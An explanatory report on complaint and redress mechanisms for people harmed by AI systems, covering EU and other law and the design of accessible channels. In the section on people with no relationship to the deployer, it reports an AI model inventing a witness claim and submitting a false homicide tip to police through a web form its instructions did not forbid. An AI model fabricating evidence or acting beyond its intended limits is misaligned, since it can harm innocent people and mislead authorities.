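# Designing complaint and redress mechanisms for people harmed by AI systems

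## What a redress mechanism is and what it has to achieve

A redress mechanism is a procedure through which people can complain about a harm they have suffered, have someone examine the complaint and get the harm put right. People need such mechanisms for AI systems because organisations now use these systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a welfare payment, a job interview or an account on a platform. Police forces also use them on people who never applied for anything. Redress can mean changing the decision, apologising, paying compensation or preventing a repeat, and each of these measures is a remedy. The complainant is the person who says that an AI system harmed them, or whoever acts for that person.

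### Two people with a complaint

In Austria, a mobile phone operator relied on an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the scoring company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the score. The company went to court, pleading trade secrecy, and lost. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that it had broken EU data protection law, and that decision became final.

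CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused, saying the company had explained enough, although it had given her no further information since the ruling. She sued again, and the Viennese court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In February 2025 that court held that an explanation must let the person understand and challenge the automated decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Court of Justice does not settle the dispute itself, so the case went back to Vienna more than five years after CK had won it.

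AI systems can harm people who have not applied for anything, as Angela Lipps alleges happened to her. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes the complaint she filed in a US federal court. A police investigator in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran facial recognition software on a fake identity card carried by a bank theft suspect, and the software matched it to Lipps's social media photograph as a potential lead. A detective in neighbouring Fargo then requested an arrest warrant. In July 2025 police arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old in Tennessee who, according to the complaint, had never been to North Dakota. She was held until Christmas Eve, by which time she and her lawyer had produced bank records placing her in Tennessee, and she had lost her home and her car. She is suing the city of Fargo and the detective for $10 million.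 These are one side's allegations, and part of her detention in Tennessee concerned alleged probation violations unrelated to the thefts. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* puts the number of wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years at over a dozen.

CK at least knew who had turned her down. Lipps had no account, contract or application with anyone involved, so she could not have used a complaint form open only to registered customers.

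### Deployers and providers

The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system on or for people, and the provider is the one that built or supplied it. In CK's case, the phone operator that used the score was the deployer, and Dun & Bradstreet, which produced it, was the provider. Lipps's case involved two police departments, one that ran the search and another that acted on the result. Her lawsuit names only the city whose detective sought the warrant.

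When different organisations build and use an AI system, each can blame another for the harm. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traces 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build, use or govern AI. Job applicants sued Workday, a software company, over screening tools that they say discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it only supplied software and that employers made the hiring decisions, but the court rejected this argument. When a customer complained about misleading advice from Air Canada's chatbot, the airline went further and claimed that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-profile disputes, so the collection is good evidence of which tactics exist but not of how often organisations use them.

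In *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a group of experts that reports to the UN Human Rights Council, argues that a business's responsibility to respect human rights extends to AI systems it uses but did not develop. This rule also makes practical sense, because the deployer made the decision and usually holds the file, so it can often reverse the outcome without understanding the model. CK's phone operator could have sold her a contract the same afternoon, but it probably could not have explained the score or corrected the formula, because the provider controlled both.

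*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, reduces this problem to two conditions, consensus and achievability. Consensus means that the organisations whose cooperation a remedy needs agree to it or are effectively compelled to provide it. Achievability means that the remedy is physically, technically and legally possible for them. An explanation for CK looks achievable, but for years there was no consensus to give her one. A deployer that has promised to fix a fault in a model it only rents may have agreed to a remedy it cannot achieve.

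### Where a complaint can go

A complainant has four places to turn, and they differ mainly in what each can order.

| Route | What it can do | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Reverse the decision, correct data, apologise, pay, change how it uses the system | Judges its own conduct; nobody outside compels it |
| Independent non-judicial body | Investigate and recommend any of those measures; some schemes can bind the deployer | Often depends on the deployer's cooperation |
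| Regulator | Order disclosure, stop an unlawful practice, impose fines | Enforces particular laws; a fine does not compensate the complainant |
| Court | Order damages and other remedies that the law provides | Cost, delay, burden of proof |

An internal complaint process is the deployer's own procedure for receiving complaints and reviewing decisions. It is normally the quickest route and the only one where the person deciding the complaint can also carry out the remedy, but the deployer may prefer not to find fault. When a user of the US National Eating Disorders Association's wellness chatbot reported troubling advice, one of the association's executives accused the user of fabricating it. Pi and colleagues record that the association acknowledged the problem only after public scrutiny and confirming evidence.

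Independent reviewers are bodies outside the deployer that examine complaints and issue findings. The best known is the ombudsman, which investigates complaints free of charge and usually recommends a remedy, though some ombudsman schemes can make binding decisions. Committees and dispute settlement bodies do similar work. A regulator may also review individual complaints, as the Austrian data protection authority did for CK, but it has to enforce the law as well as help the complainant. It may also struggle to enforce its decisions against a foreign company. Several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, which has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

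Courts can issue the strongest orders, but those orders also take the most effort to obtain. In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio is still suing a detective two years after his 2024 arrest for check fraud, which he says rested solely on a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November to dismiss the case. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and held that qualified immunity, a doctrine that often shields US officials from personal liability, does not protect the detective at this stage.

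These bodies' findings are either binding rulings or soft law. The losing side is legally obliged to carry out a binding ruling, and if it does not, the winner can ask the state to enforce it. The Austrian decision of 2019 was binding. Soft law consists of standards and findings that carry authority but that no court will enforce. It includes most ombudsman recommendations and the findings of UN treaty bodies, which are committees of independent experts that each monitor one UN human rights treaty. A treaty body's finding on an individual complaint is called its Views. When a soft-law finding works, it does so through the issuer's standing, through publicity, or because the deployer would rather comply than face something harsher.

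### What putting it right can consist of

The usual vocabulary for remedies comes from the UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005), which is soft law. The Assembly wrote it for victims of gross human rights violations and serious breaches of the law of war, and stated in the preamble that the principles "do not entail new international or domestic legal obligations". A harm such as a refused phone contract falls far below that threshold, but the text's five forms of reparation are still a good way to classify remedies for smaller harms, partly because the Assembly tied the remedy to the gravity of the violation and the circumstances of each case.

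- **Restitution** returns the person, as far as possible, to the position they were in before. For CK that would be a fresh decision on the contract. For Lipps, release restored her liberty, but it did not give back the home or the car.
- **Compensation** pays for damage that money can measure, including lost earnings, lost opportunities, legal costs and moral damage.
- **Rehabilitation** means medical and psychological care, and legal and social services. It would matter to someone coming out of months in jail and hardly at all to someone without a phone contract.
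- **Satisfaction** covers stopping a continuing violation, establishing and publishing the facts, a public apology that accepts responsibility, an official declaration that restores a person's reputation, and sanctions against those liable.
- **Guarantees of non-repetition** change the conditions that allowed the harm, for instance through training, codes of conduct or law reform. With an AI system, the equivalent might be a corrected model or a ban on arrests that rest on a match alone.

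Most complaints about AI need a combination of remedies. If a wrongly scored applicant receives money but the record is not corrected, they will face the same score at the next company. An apology with no change to the system leaves the next applicant exposed to the same error. A systemic remedy changes the AI system or procedure in a way that also protects people who did not complain. Systemic remedies come mainly from guarantees of non-repetition, although one complainant's restitution can become systemic if the deployer applies the same correction to everyone.

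Governments have put much of their effort into preventing harm before deployment, but these remedies are still needed because the preventive instruments have known weaknesses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that impact assessments turn into checklists that few organisations revisit, and that conformity assessment, the legal check before a system goes on the EU market, is mostly self-assessment. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights adds that where states deploy AI, analysis of the adverse effects has largely come after the harm.

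Better assessments would help, but some people would still be harmed. A system that decides a million cases with 99% accuracy still gets 10,000 wrong. Some harms also occur because people break sensible rules for using a system. Osorio was jailed even though, according to his complaint, his local police department already had a policy that a facial recognition match could supply a lead but could not establish identity by itself.

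Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a different argument, which would apply even to a very accurate system. People subject to a decision cannot see the system's error rate, and instead judge whether someone is exercising power over them rightfully. For that they need what Abiri calls a "credible second look", with accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. The argument rests on research into how people respond to authorities in general, so it supports the claim that people want a second look more strongly than the claim that any particular AI complaint scheme satisfies them. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) recommends judging responsible AI by whether people can challenge decisions and obtain a remedy.

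### Redress as a chain

A harmed person gets a remedy only if several things happen in turn. They must learn of the harm, they must complain, the reviewer must decide for them, and the deployer must carry out the remedy. The share of harmed people whom a mechanism puts right is therefore a product:

share put right = share who learn of the harm × share of those who complain × uphold rate × implementation rate

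The uphold rate is the share of examined complaints that the reviewer decides for the complainant. The implementation rate is the share of adverse findings whose remedies the deployer carries out. This rate means little unless the reader knows who judged whether a remedy was carried out and what they counted as carrying it out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI-assisted process wrongly decides against 10,000 people, and 60% of them, or 6,000, learn of it. If 12% of those complain, the reviewer receives 720 complaints. If the reviewer upholds 80% of these, or 576, and deployers carry out 35% of the remedies, about 200 of the 10,000 people get a remedy.

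| Invented scenario | Learn | Complain | Upheld | Carried out | People put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 12% | 80% | 35% | about 200 |
| Implementation raised to 99% | 60% | 12% | 80% | 99% | about 570 |
| Complaint rate tripled | 60% | 36% | 80% | 35% | about 600 |
| Both changes | 60% | 36% | 80% | 99% | about 1,710 |

Near-perfect compliance does almost as much good as tripling the complaint rate. Compliance cannot rise above 100%, so from 35% it can multiply the result by less than three, while a complaint rate of 12% could in principle rise more than eightfold. But tripling complaints also triples the reviewer's caseload, from 720 to 2,160, and a reviewer that cannot cope will become slower or more careless. Better compliance adds no cases, at least at first.

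The formula simplifies in several ways. Its uphold rate covers only people who were wronged, whereas an ombudsman's published rate also includes complaints that deserved to fail, so a low published rate does not necessarily mean that the ombudsman is missing good cases. The rates also affect one another. People who hear that deployers ignore findings have less reason to complain, and a campaign for more complaints may bring in weaker ones. Finally, the formula counts only the number of people, so it gives six months in jail the same weight as a refused phone contract, and a remedy after five years the same weight as one after five days.

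Even so, it shows where a mechanism loses people. CK got through every stage except the last. A rejected job applicant may drop out at the first, since a rejection email seldom reveals what software sorted the applications. Each design step mainly affects one of the four rates. Legal duties to notify and explain raise the share who learn of a harm, and an easily found, free channel raises the share who complain. Careful internal review, backed by a competent independent body, affects the uphold rate. Precisely worded remedies, follow-up, and the choice between advice and binding rulings affect implementation. Follow-up is the work a reviewer does after a finding to learn whether the remedy arrived and to press for it. Implementation rates vary widely, with deployers and public offices carrying out most ombudsman recommendations and states carrying out far fewer treaty body Views.

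Only a systemic remedy can help people who never complain. If a single upheld complaint among the 576 leads the deployer to find the fault and decide all 10,000 cases again, the correction also reaches the 4,000 people who never knew anything had gone wrong.

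## Finding out which complaint rights the law already gives

A new complaint mechanism adds to legal rights that people already have, and a deployer can seldom contract out of those rights. CK won her explanation under data protection law, years before the EU had an AI Act. Anyone designing a scheme in Europe now has to read both laws together, along with the liability rules under which courts award money. All of them formally give a harmed person a way to bring a complaint or claim, but they differ sharply in whether anyone has to respond.

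### Complaining under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or company complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems and penalises breaches, if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. The law firm Steptoe notes in *What are the rights provided by the AI Act?* that complainants need not show damage and apparently need no personal stake, and that companies could use the right against competitors. Someone in Angela Lipps's position, with no account or contract, could therefore complain, and so could a campaign group that had not yet found a victim.

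The authority owes the complainant very little in return. Under the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, authorities take complaints into account in their market surveillance work and handle them under their own procedures. The article gives complainants no right to a reply, a decision, a remedy, or an appeal if the authority does nothing. In effect the complaint is a tip to an inspector, which may lead to an investigation, a corrective order or a fine without the authority telling the complainant. National administrative law may add more rights, and because authorities write their own procedures, an authority could choose to promise an acknowledgement, reasons and a deadline.

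A tip can still be worth giving. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, which few individuals could get without a court order. Since 2 August 2026, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have also been able to request documents through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. A job applicant who suspects discrimination may do best to complain to both the authority and an equality body, since an equality body can often act for the person as well as enforce the law.

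Some complaints fall to the European Commission's AI Office. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office may use its investigative powers after an Article 85 complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation, but it does not have to. If a national authority asks it to look into a case, it must state within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it will not. Individual complainants get no such answer. The company under investigation may see the file and challenge the decision before the Court of Justice, and any fine goes into the EU budget.

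Article 99(10) most clearly protects the company facing a fine, although lawyers sometimes list it beside Article 85 as a right of redress. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* requires "effective judicial remedies and due process" when an authority uses the article's powers to impose penalties. This would be little help to a complainant who wanted to sue an authority for failing to impose a fine.

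Finding the right authority can also be difficult. Member states had to designate theirs by 2 August 2025. In April 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points named five (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) and marked those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting final adoption. The other 19 entries were blank, so a member of the public could not use the list to find an authority in those countries, even in Denmark, which had designated its authorities by law in 2025. The legislators gave delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A listed contact point also does not necessarily provide a complaint form. On 31 July 2026 the Commission opened its own channel, described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but it serves companies that build on other companies' models,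 not people harmed by the results.

### The right to an explanation, and its missing subject

Article 86 is addressed to the deployer. In the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 86* sets out, a person may ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Four conditions apply:

- the deployer took the decision on the basis of the system's output;
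- the system is high-risk and appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as credit scoring, recruitment, welfare eligibility and policing, leaving aside critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way;
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition is generous because the person's own view of the harm is enough. Article 86 does not apply where EU or national law makes an exception, which may matter most in policing, or where EU law already provides the same right. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, data protection law has provided that right for fully automated decisions. Article 86 therefore mainly extends it to the many decisions that an official or loan officer makes using a score.

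Article 86 gives people no right to have the decision changed, but it can help them use other rights. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, says the explanation has to contain enough for the consumer to challenge the decision. An explanation stating only that "an automated tool supported our assessment" would not be enough.

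Very few people can use the right yet. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave its starting date as 2 August 2026, which is still formally correct because the Digital Omnibus did not change Articles 85 and 86. But the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Section 1 contains the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, and until it applies, Article 86 seems to cover almost no systems. A complainant could argue that a system only needs to be listed in Annex III, and the Omnibus does not settle this, but a scheme should not depend on that argument succeeding. The deployer's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them is in Section 3, so it is also postponed to December 2027.

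The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit before the date extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. On a literal reading, a lender using a scoring system launched in 2025 and never redesigned might not owe an Article 86 explanation in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

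People can already use Article 85 to complain about breaches of some of the Act's other rules. The bans on manipulative systems, social scoring and building face databases by untargeted scraping of photographs have applied since February 2025. Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, have applied since August 2026, and the ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent has applied since 2 December. Someone whose photograph went into a scraped face database can complain now, but someone rejected by a carelessly built recruitment tool generally cannot, at least under this Act.

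### Data protection law: an authority that has to answer

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, has applied since 2018 and gives people a much stronger basis for a complaint. It covers a decision about a person whenever the system processes that person's data, as most of these systems do. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The controller is usually the deployer, but a scoring company can be one too.

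Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only where a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Before that judgment, the scoring company and the lender could each attribute the decision to the other.

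The GDPR differs most clearly from the AI Act in the duties it gives authorities. Under Articles 57 and 77 of the GDPR, a data protection authority must handle each complaint free of charge, investigate it as far as appropriate and tell the complainant the outcome. Under Article 78, the complainant can take the authority to court if they disagree with a legally binding decision, or if the authority has not handled the complaint or has told them nothing for three months.

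Two judgments show what these duties require. The first, also from December 2023, concerned people who wanted SCHUFA to delete records of their discharge from insolvency. The Court of Justice held that a complaint is not a kind of petition, and that national courts must be able to review the authority's decision in full, on the facts as well as the law. The second, from September 2024, concerned a savings bank employee who had looked up a customer's data without authorisation. The bank had disciplined the employee, and the authority decided that no further action was needed. The Court held that an authority need not impose a fine or use its other corrective powers where this is not necessary to remedy the breach. A complainant therefore has a right to a proper investigation and a reasoned answer, but no right to have the other side punished.

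The data protection authority can order a controller to correct or erase data, answer a request or stop an unlawful practice, but it cannot award damages. To get damages, the complainant has to sue the controller under Articles 79 and 82 of the GDPR, and can do so while the complaint is pending. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that distress does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness to be compensated, but the claimant has to prove they suffered it.

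As CK found, a right to an answer does little to get a ruling carried out. EU legislators have at least begun to address delay with a regulation, adopted in 2025, that sets deadlines for cross-border complaints from April 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so a designer should recheck its text before a scheme opens.

### Claims for money

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people to prove that someone's fault in building or using an AI system had harmed them. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant had shown fault, courts could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the system's output, unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that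 year. Fault claims therefore still depend on the national laws of the 27 member states, and claimants often have to prove what happened inside an AI system they cannot inspect.

The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and, for the first time, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person does not have to prove fault, only a defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order disclosure, and they can presume the defect or the link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive will not help most people who complain about AI decisions. It provides compensation only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss or corruption of private data, not for a wrongly refused loan, a lost job opportunity or discrimination.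 Liability falls on manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, so a deployer is liable only in special cases, for instance after substantially modifying the system.

### Rights outside EU law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 14 requires parties to make accessible and effective remedies available for human rights violations that result from AI systems. They must ensure that affected people have enough information to contest a decision that a system made or substantially informed, and can complain to a competent authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights. The convention goes further than the AI Act on remedies because it mentions contesting the decision. But it binds only the states that ratify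 it, and it needed five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, before it could enter into force. Governments also have leeway in how they apply it to private companies. A harmed person can rarely rely on the convention directly, but a designer of a complaint mechanism can use Article 14 as a specification.

UK law now covers complaints made directly to the deployer. Since 19 June 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has required a controller to make it easy to complain about a breach of data protection law, for example by providing an electronic form. It must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days, take appropriate steps without undue delay and tell the complainant the outcome. The act also replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Organisations may now make solely automated decisions more freely, but must tell people about them and let them make representations,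 obtain human intervention and contest the result.

People can also take a complaint about a controller to the UK's data protection regulator, but British law gives them weaker rights at this stage than EU law does. A tribunal can order the regulator to make progress on a complaint but does not decide whether the regulator's decision was right. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held, in a case brought by Ben Delo, that the regulator need not reach a definite conclusion on every complaint.

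In the United States, some of the most specific rights are in state privacy laws. Minnesota's, in force since July 2025, lets a consumer question the result of profiling that led to a significant decision. The company must give the reason and, where feasible, explain what the consumer could do to get a different decision next time. If the data were wrong, the consumer can have them corrected and the decision made again. Few laws anywhere come as close to what CK needed, but Minnesota's excludes people acting as employees or job applicants, and only the state attorney general can enforce it.

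From 1 January 2027, California's regulations on automated decision-making technology will generally require companies that use it for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs, to let people opt out. A company can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. This exemption may persuade companies to offer appeals they would never have offered voluntarily. A 2024 Colorado law provides for correction and appeal in AI decisions, but lawmakers postponed its start to June 2026, and a designer should confirm the current text before relying on it.

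### Whether the existing remedies are enough

The EU's legislators justified Article 85's modest reach in the AI Act's *Recital 170*, which states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems harm. There is a reasonable case for this. The Act is largely product safety law, and people injured by faulty products do not seek compensation from safety inspectors. Discrimination, consumer, employment and data protection law all apply whether or not a computer was involved. A separate AI tribunal would give confused complainants another office to choose from, and two bodies might decide the same case differently.

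The omission of a right to sue was also deliberate. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no right to complain. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add one, along with a right to sue an authority that ignored a complaint for three months, closely following the GDPR. The final compromise kept the right to complain but dropped the right to sue.

Critics, including civil society groups that campaigned during the negotiations, reply that a remedy is effective only if people can use it. Discrimination law helps rejected applicants who can show a pattern, but a single applicant sees only one rejection. Data protection law is strongest where no human took part in the decision, but organisations can often add a human somewhere in the process. In 2022 the Commission thought ordinary liability rules were not good enough for AI and proposed a directive to fix them. With that directive withdrawn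 and the high-risk duties postponed, the recital relies on remedies that the Commission had considered inadequate.

The critics are mostly right, but they sometimes overstate their case. An EU resident rejected by a fully automated score can already use the GDPR to get an explanation and a human review, complain to an authority that must respond, and go to court. The recital is least convincing for partly automated decisions, harms visible only across a group, and people who never learn that a system was involved.

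Even the recital's premise is doubtful outside Europe. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed laws, policies and government action in 135 countries up to September 2025. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation writes that 28 countries have independent oversight bodies and that the EU AI Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the first edition. The Omnibus has since postponed a good part of those protections. Where countries had frameworks, Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South. Only 18% of countries required governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems, so many people may never learn that there is a score to challenge. The index measures what governments have adopted and done, not how many people obtained a remedy.

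Users of online platforms can also take disputes to dispute settlement bodies certified under the Digital Services Act. The table omits this route and lists the other rights in this section as they stand in December 2026.

| Right | Addressee | Duty to answer the complainant | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 85 | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | None in the article; the authority takes the complaint into account | Investigation, corrective order or fine; no personal remedy |
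| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Must explain; the article sets no deadline. Little practical use before December 2027 | Explanation only |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Controller | Normally one month, extendable by two | Human review, and possibly a new decision |
| GDPR, Articles 77 and 78 | Data protection authority, then a court | Must handle the complaint; the complainant can sue after three months' silence | Order to correct data, explain or stop; fine; no damages |
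| GDPR, Articles 79 and 82 | Court, against the controller | Judgment | Court order, compensation |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Court, against the manufacturer or others in the supply chain | Judgment | Compensation for injury, property damage or lost private data |
| Council of Europe convention, Articles 14 and 15 | States that ratify it | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
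| UK complaint duty | Controller | Acknowledge within 30 days, respond without undue delay, report the outcome | Whatever the controller agrees to; then a complaint to the regulator |
| Minnesota privacy law | Company | Normally 45 days, extendable once | Reasons, corrected data, decision made again |
| California regulations, from January 2027 | Company | Must offer an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | Decision without the technology, or a decision overturned |

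## Making sure harmed people can find and use the channel

A legal right to complain helps only the people who use it, and many harmed people never get their case examined. Some never learn that an AI system was involved, or take its mistake for bad luck. Others know what happened but cannot find the right office, have no evidence, fear the consequences of complaining or run out of energy. Designers can reduce each of these obstacles, though usually with some drawback.

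### Telling people that a system was used

In February 2017 the police in Pittsburgh began using a tool that predicted where serious violent crime was likely, and commanders sent patrols there. According to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), which traced 40 campaigns against disputed algorithms, the public learned of the tool only in October 2018, 20 months later. Carnegie Mellon University, the developer, had announced the model earlier, apparently in October 2017, in a one-line news item on its website titled *Helping Stop Crime Before It Occurs*, but such an item is unlikely to reach someone whom a patrol stops in the street.

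According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project*, the tool predicted places, not people, and used no racial or demographic data. The project's own evaluation found that serious violent crime fell by 34% in the temporary hot spots and that 20,000 patrols led to only four arrests. Even if these results are right, they leave out people whom officers stopped, questioned and let go, who are the most likely to have had a complaint. The project ended in December 2019. Route Fifty (2020) reported that Mayor Bill Peduto had no plans to restart it and shared concerns that predictive policing could worsen racial inequities.

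Deployers usually put the notice in the decision itself, because they are writing to the person anyway. Alabama's SB 63, in force since 1 October 2026, makes health insurers disclose any use of AI in coverage reviews and forbids them to deny coverage on the basis of AI alone, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision*. But once every letter carries the same sentence about AI, readers will skip it. A specific reason is more useful because the recipient can check it against the facts. Since January 2026, a US federal rule has required insurers to give specific reasons when they refuse to approve treatment in advance, California Insider reports. A good notice would give the reason for the decision, the system's part in it, and the address and deadline for complaints.

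Pittsburgh's police did not write to the people affected, so notice by letter would have failed there. Systems that monitor places or crowds need public notice before they start. Seattle requires its city council to approve each new use of surveillance technology, which gives residents time to ask questions. Police can reasonably keep the day's predicted hot spots secret, because publishing them would show offenders which areas to avoid, but that reason hardly applies to the tool's existence, its purpose or the office that takes complaints about it.

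An independent reviewer can also order an organisation to notify people after the event. In 2021 Finland's data protection ombudsman found that police had unlawfully used Clearview AI's facial recognition software to look for possible victims of child sexual abuse, and ordered the police to inform the people they could identify. Such notice comes late, but it gives people a chance to complain that they would not otherwise have had.

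### Recognising a harm that looks like bad luck

Even people who know about the system may not realise that it treated them wrongly. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2022. It alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 qualified applicants in all. The company offered one rejected woman an interview after she applied again with the same details but a later date of birth, which most rejected applicants don't do.

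Older research suggests that even before AI, most people with discrimination grievances did not complain. In a survey of about 5,000 American households around 1980, Richard Miller and Austin Sarat found that people with a grievance of any kind took it to the other side in about 72% of cases. For discrimination grievances, the figure was 29%. The survey is old and covers one country, but it counted only people who already thought that someone had wronged them. When an AI system rejects people silently, even fewer are likely to think so.

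Organisations can fill part of this gap because they see many cases at once. In the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, affected individuals usually acted when the harm was tangible and easy to attribute, while public-interest groups took up diffuse harms that no single person could trace. A mechanism should therefore let unions, consumer groups and equality bodies complain, with or without a named victim. EU data protection law already lets people mandate a non-profit to complain for them, and each member state can decide whether non-profits may also act without a mandate.

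An organisation complaining on someone's behalf may pick cases that suit its campaign, or prefer a public fight to a quick settlement that the person would have accepted. Requiring the person's consent whenever the remedy concerns them individually addresses most of this problem. Consent matters less when the complaint concerns only the system, and requiring it there would exclude harms that the people affected have not yet noticed.

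### People with no relationship to the deployer

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model developed by the AI company Anthropic, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the news blog Bot Mutiny's account of the company's report, adds that the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

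According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they did not know about the tip until the company contacted them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and investigators had never received it.

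The harm was small, partly by luck, since officials have not explained why the tip ended up as spam. If it had reached a detective and pointed to a real person, that person could have faced questions about a murder with no way of knowing that a machine had made up the evidence. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, so neither the police nor the victim's family had a reason to look for an AI company, and no complaint form would have helped them during those 81 days.

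Only the deployer could have started the process, so it should have a duty to search its own records for harm to outsiders and to warn them. By its own account, Anthropic told the police once its technical review was complete. A careful review reduces false alarms, but a deployer can send a short first warning before the review ends. EU data protection law takes this approach to personal data breaches. Organisations must normally report a breach to the authority within 72 hours of discovering it, and can add details later.

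It would also help if deployers made their agents (AI systems that act on websites on their own) identify themselves and leave a contact address whenever they submit a form. Dishonest operators will leave this information out, and others may resist because websites could then block their agents. The police can't solve the problem by demanding names, because genuine witnesses often need to stay anonymous.

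Outsiders who do find out can complain only if the rule on standing, meaning who is entitled to complain, allows it. A scheme should accept complaints from anyone who says the system affected them, without asking for an account number, so that it is open to people like Angela Lipps, whom police jailed after a facial recognition match. Open standing attracts competitors and people with general objections to AI, so a scheme can ask complainants to state how the system affected them or the person they represent. It can refer those who can't to the regulator, where Article 85 of the AI Act already lets anyone complain.

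### One entry point, and several ways to use it

Two police departments were involved in Lipps's arrest, and complainants like her shouldn't have to work out which organisation is at fault. One solution is a single entry point, run by an independent body or shared by an industry, where staff find the right organisation for them. But this adds a stage, and staff may send a case to the wrong place or treat a complaint as finished once they have forwarded it.

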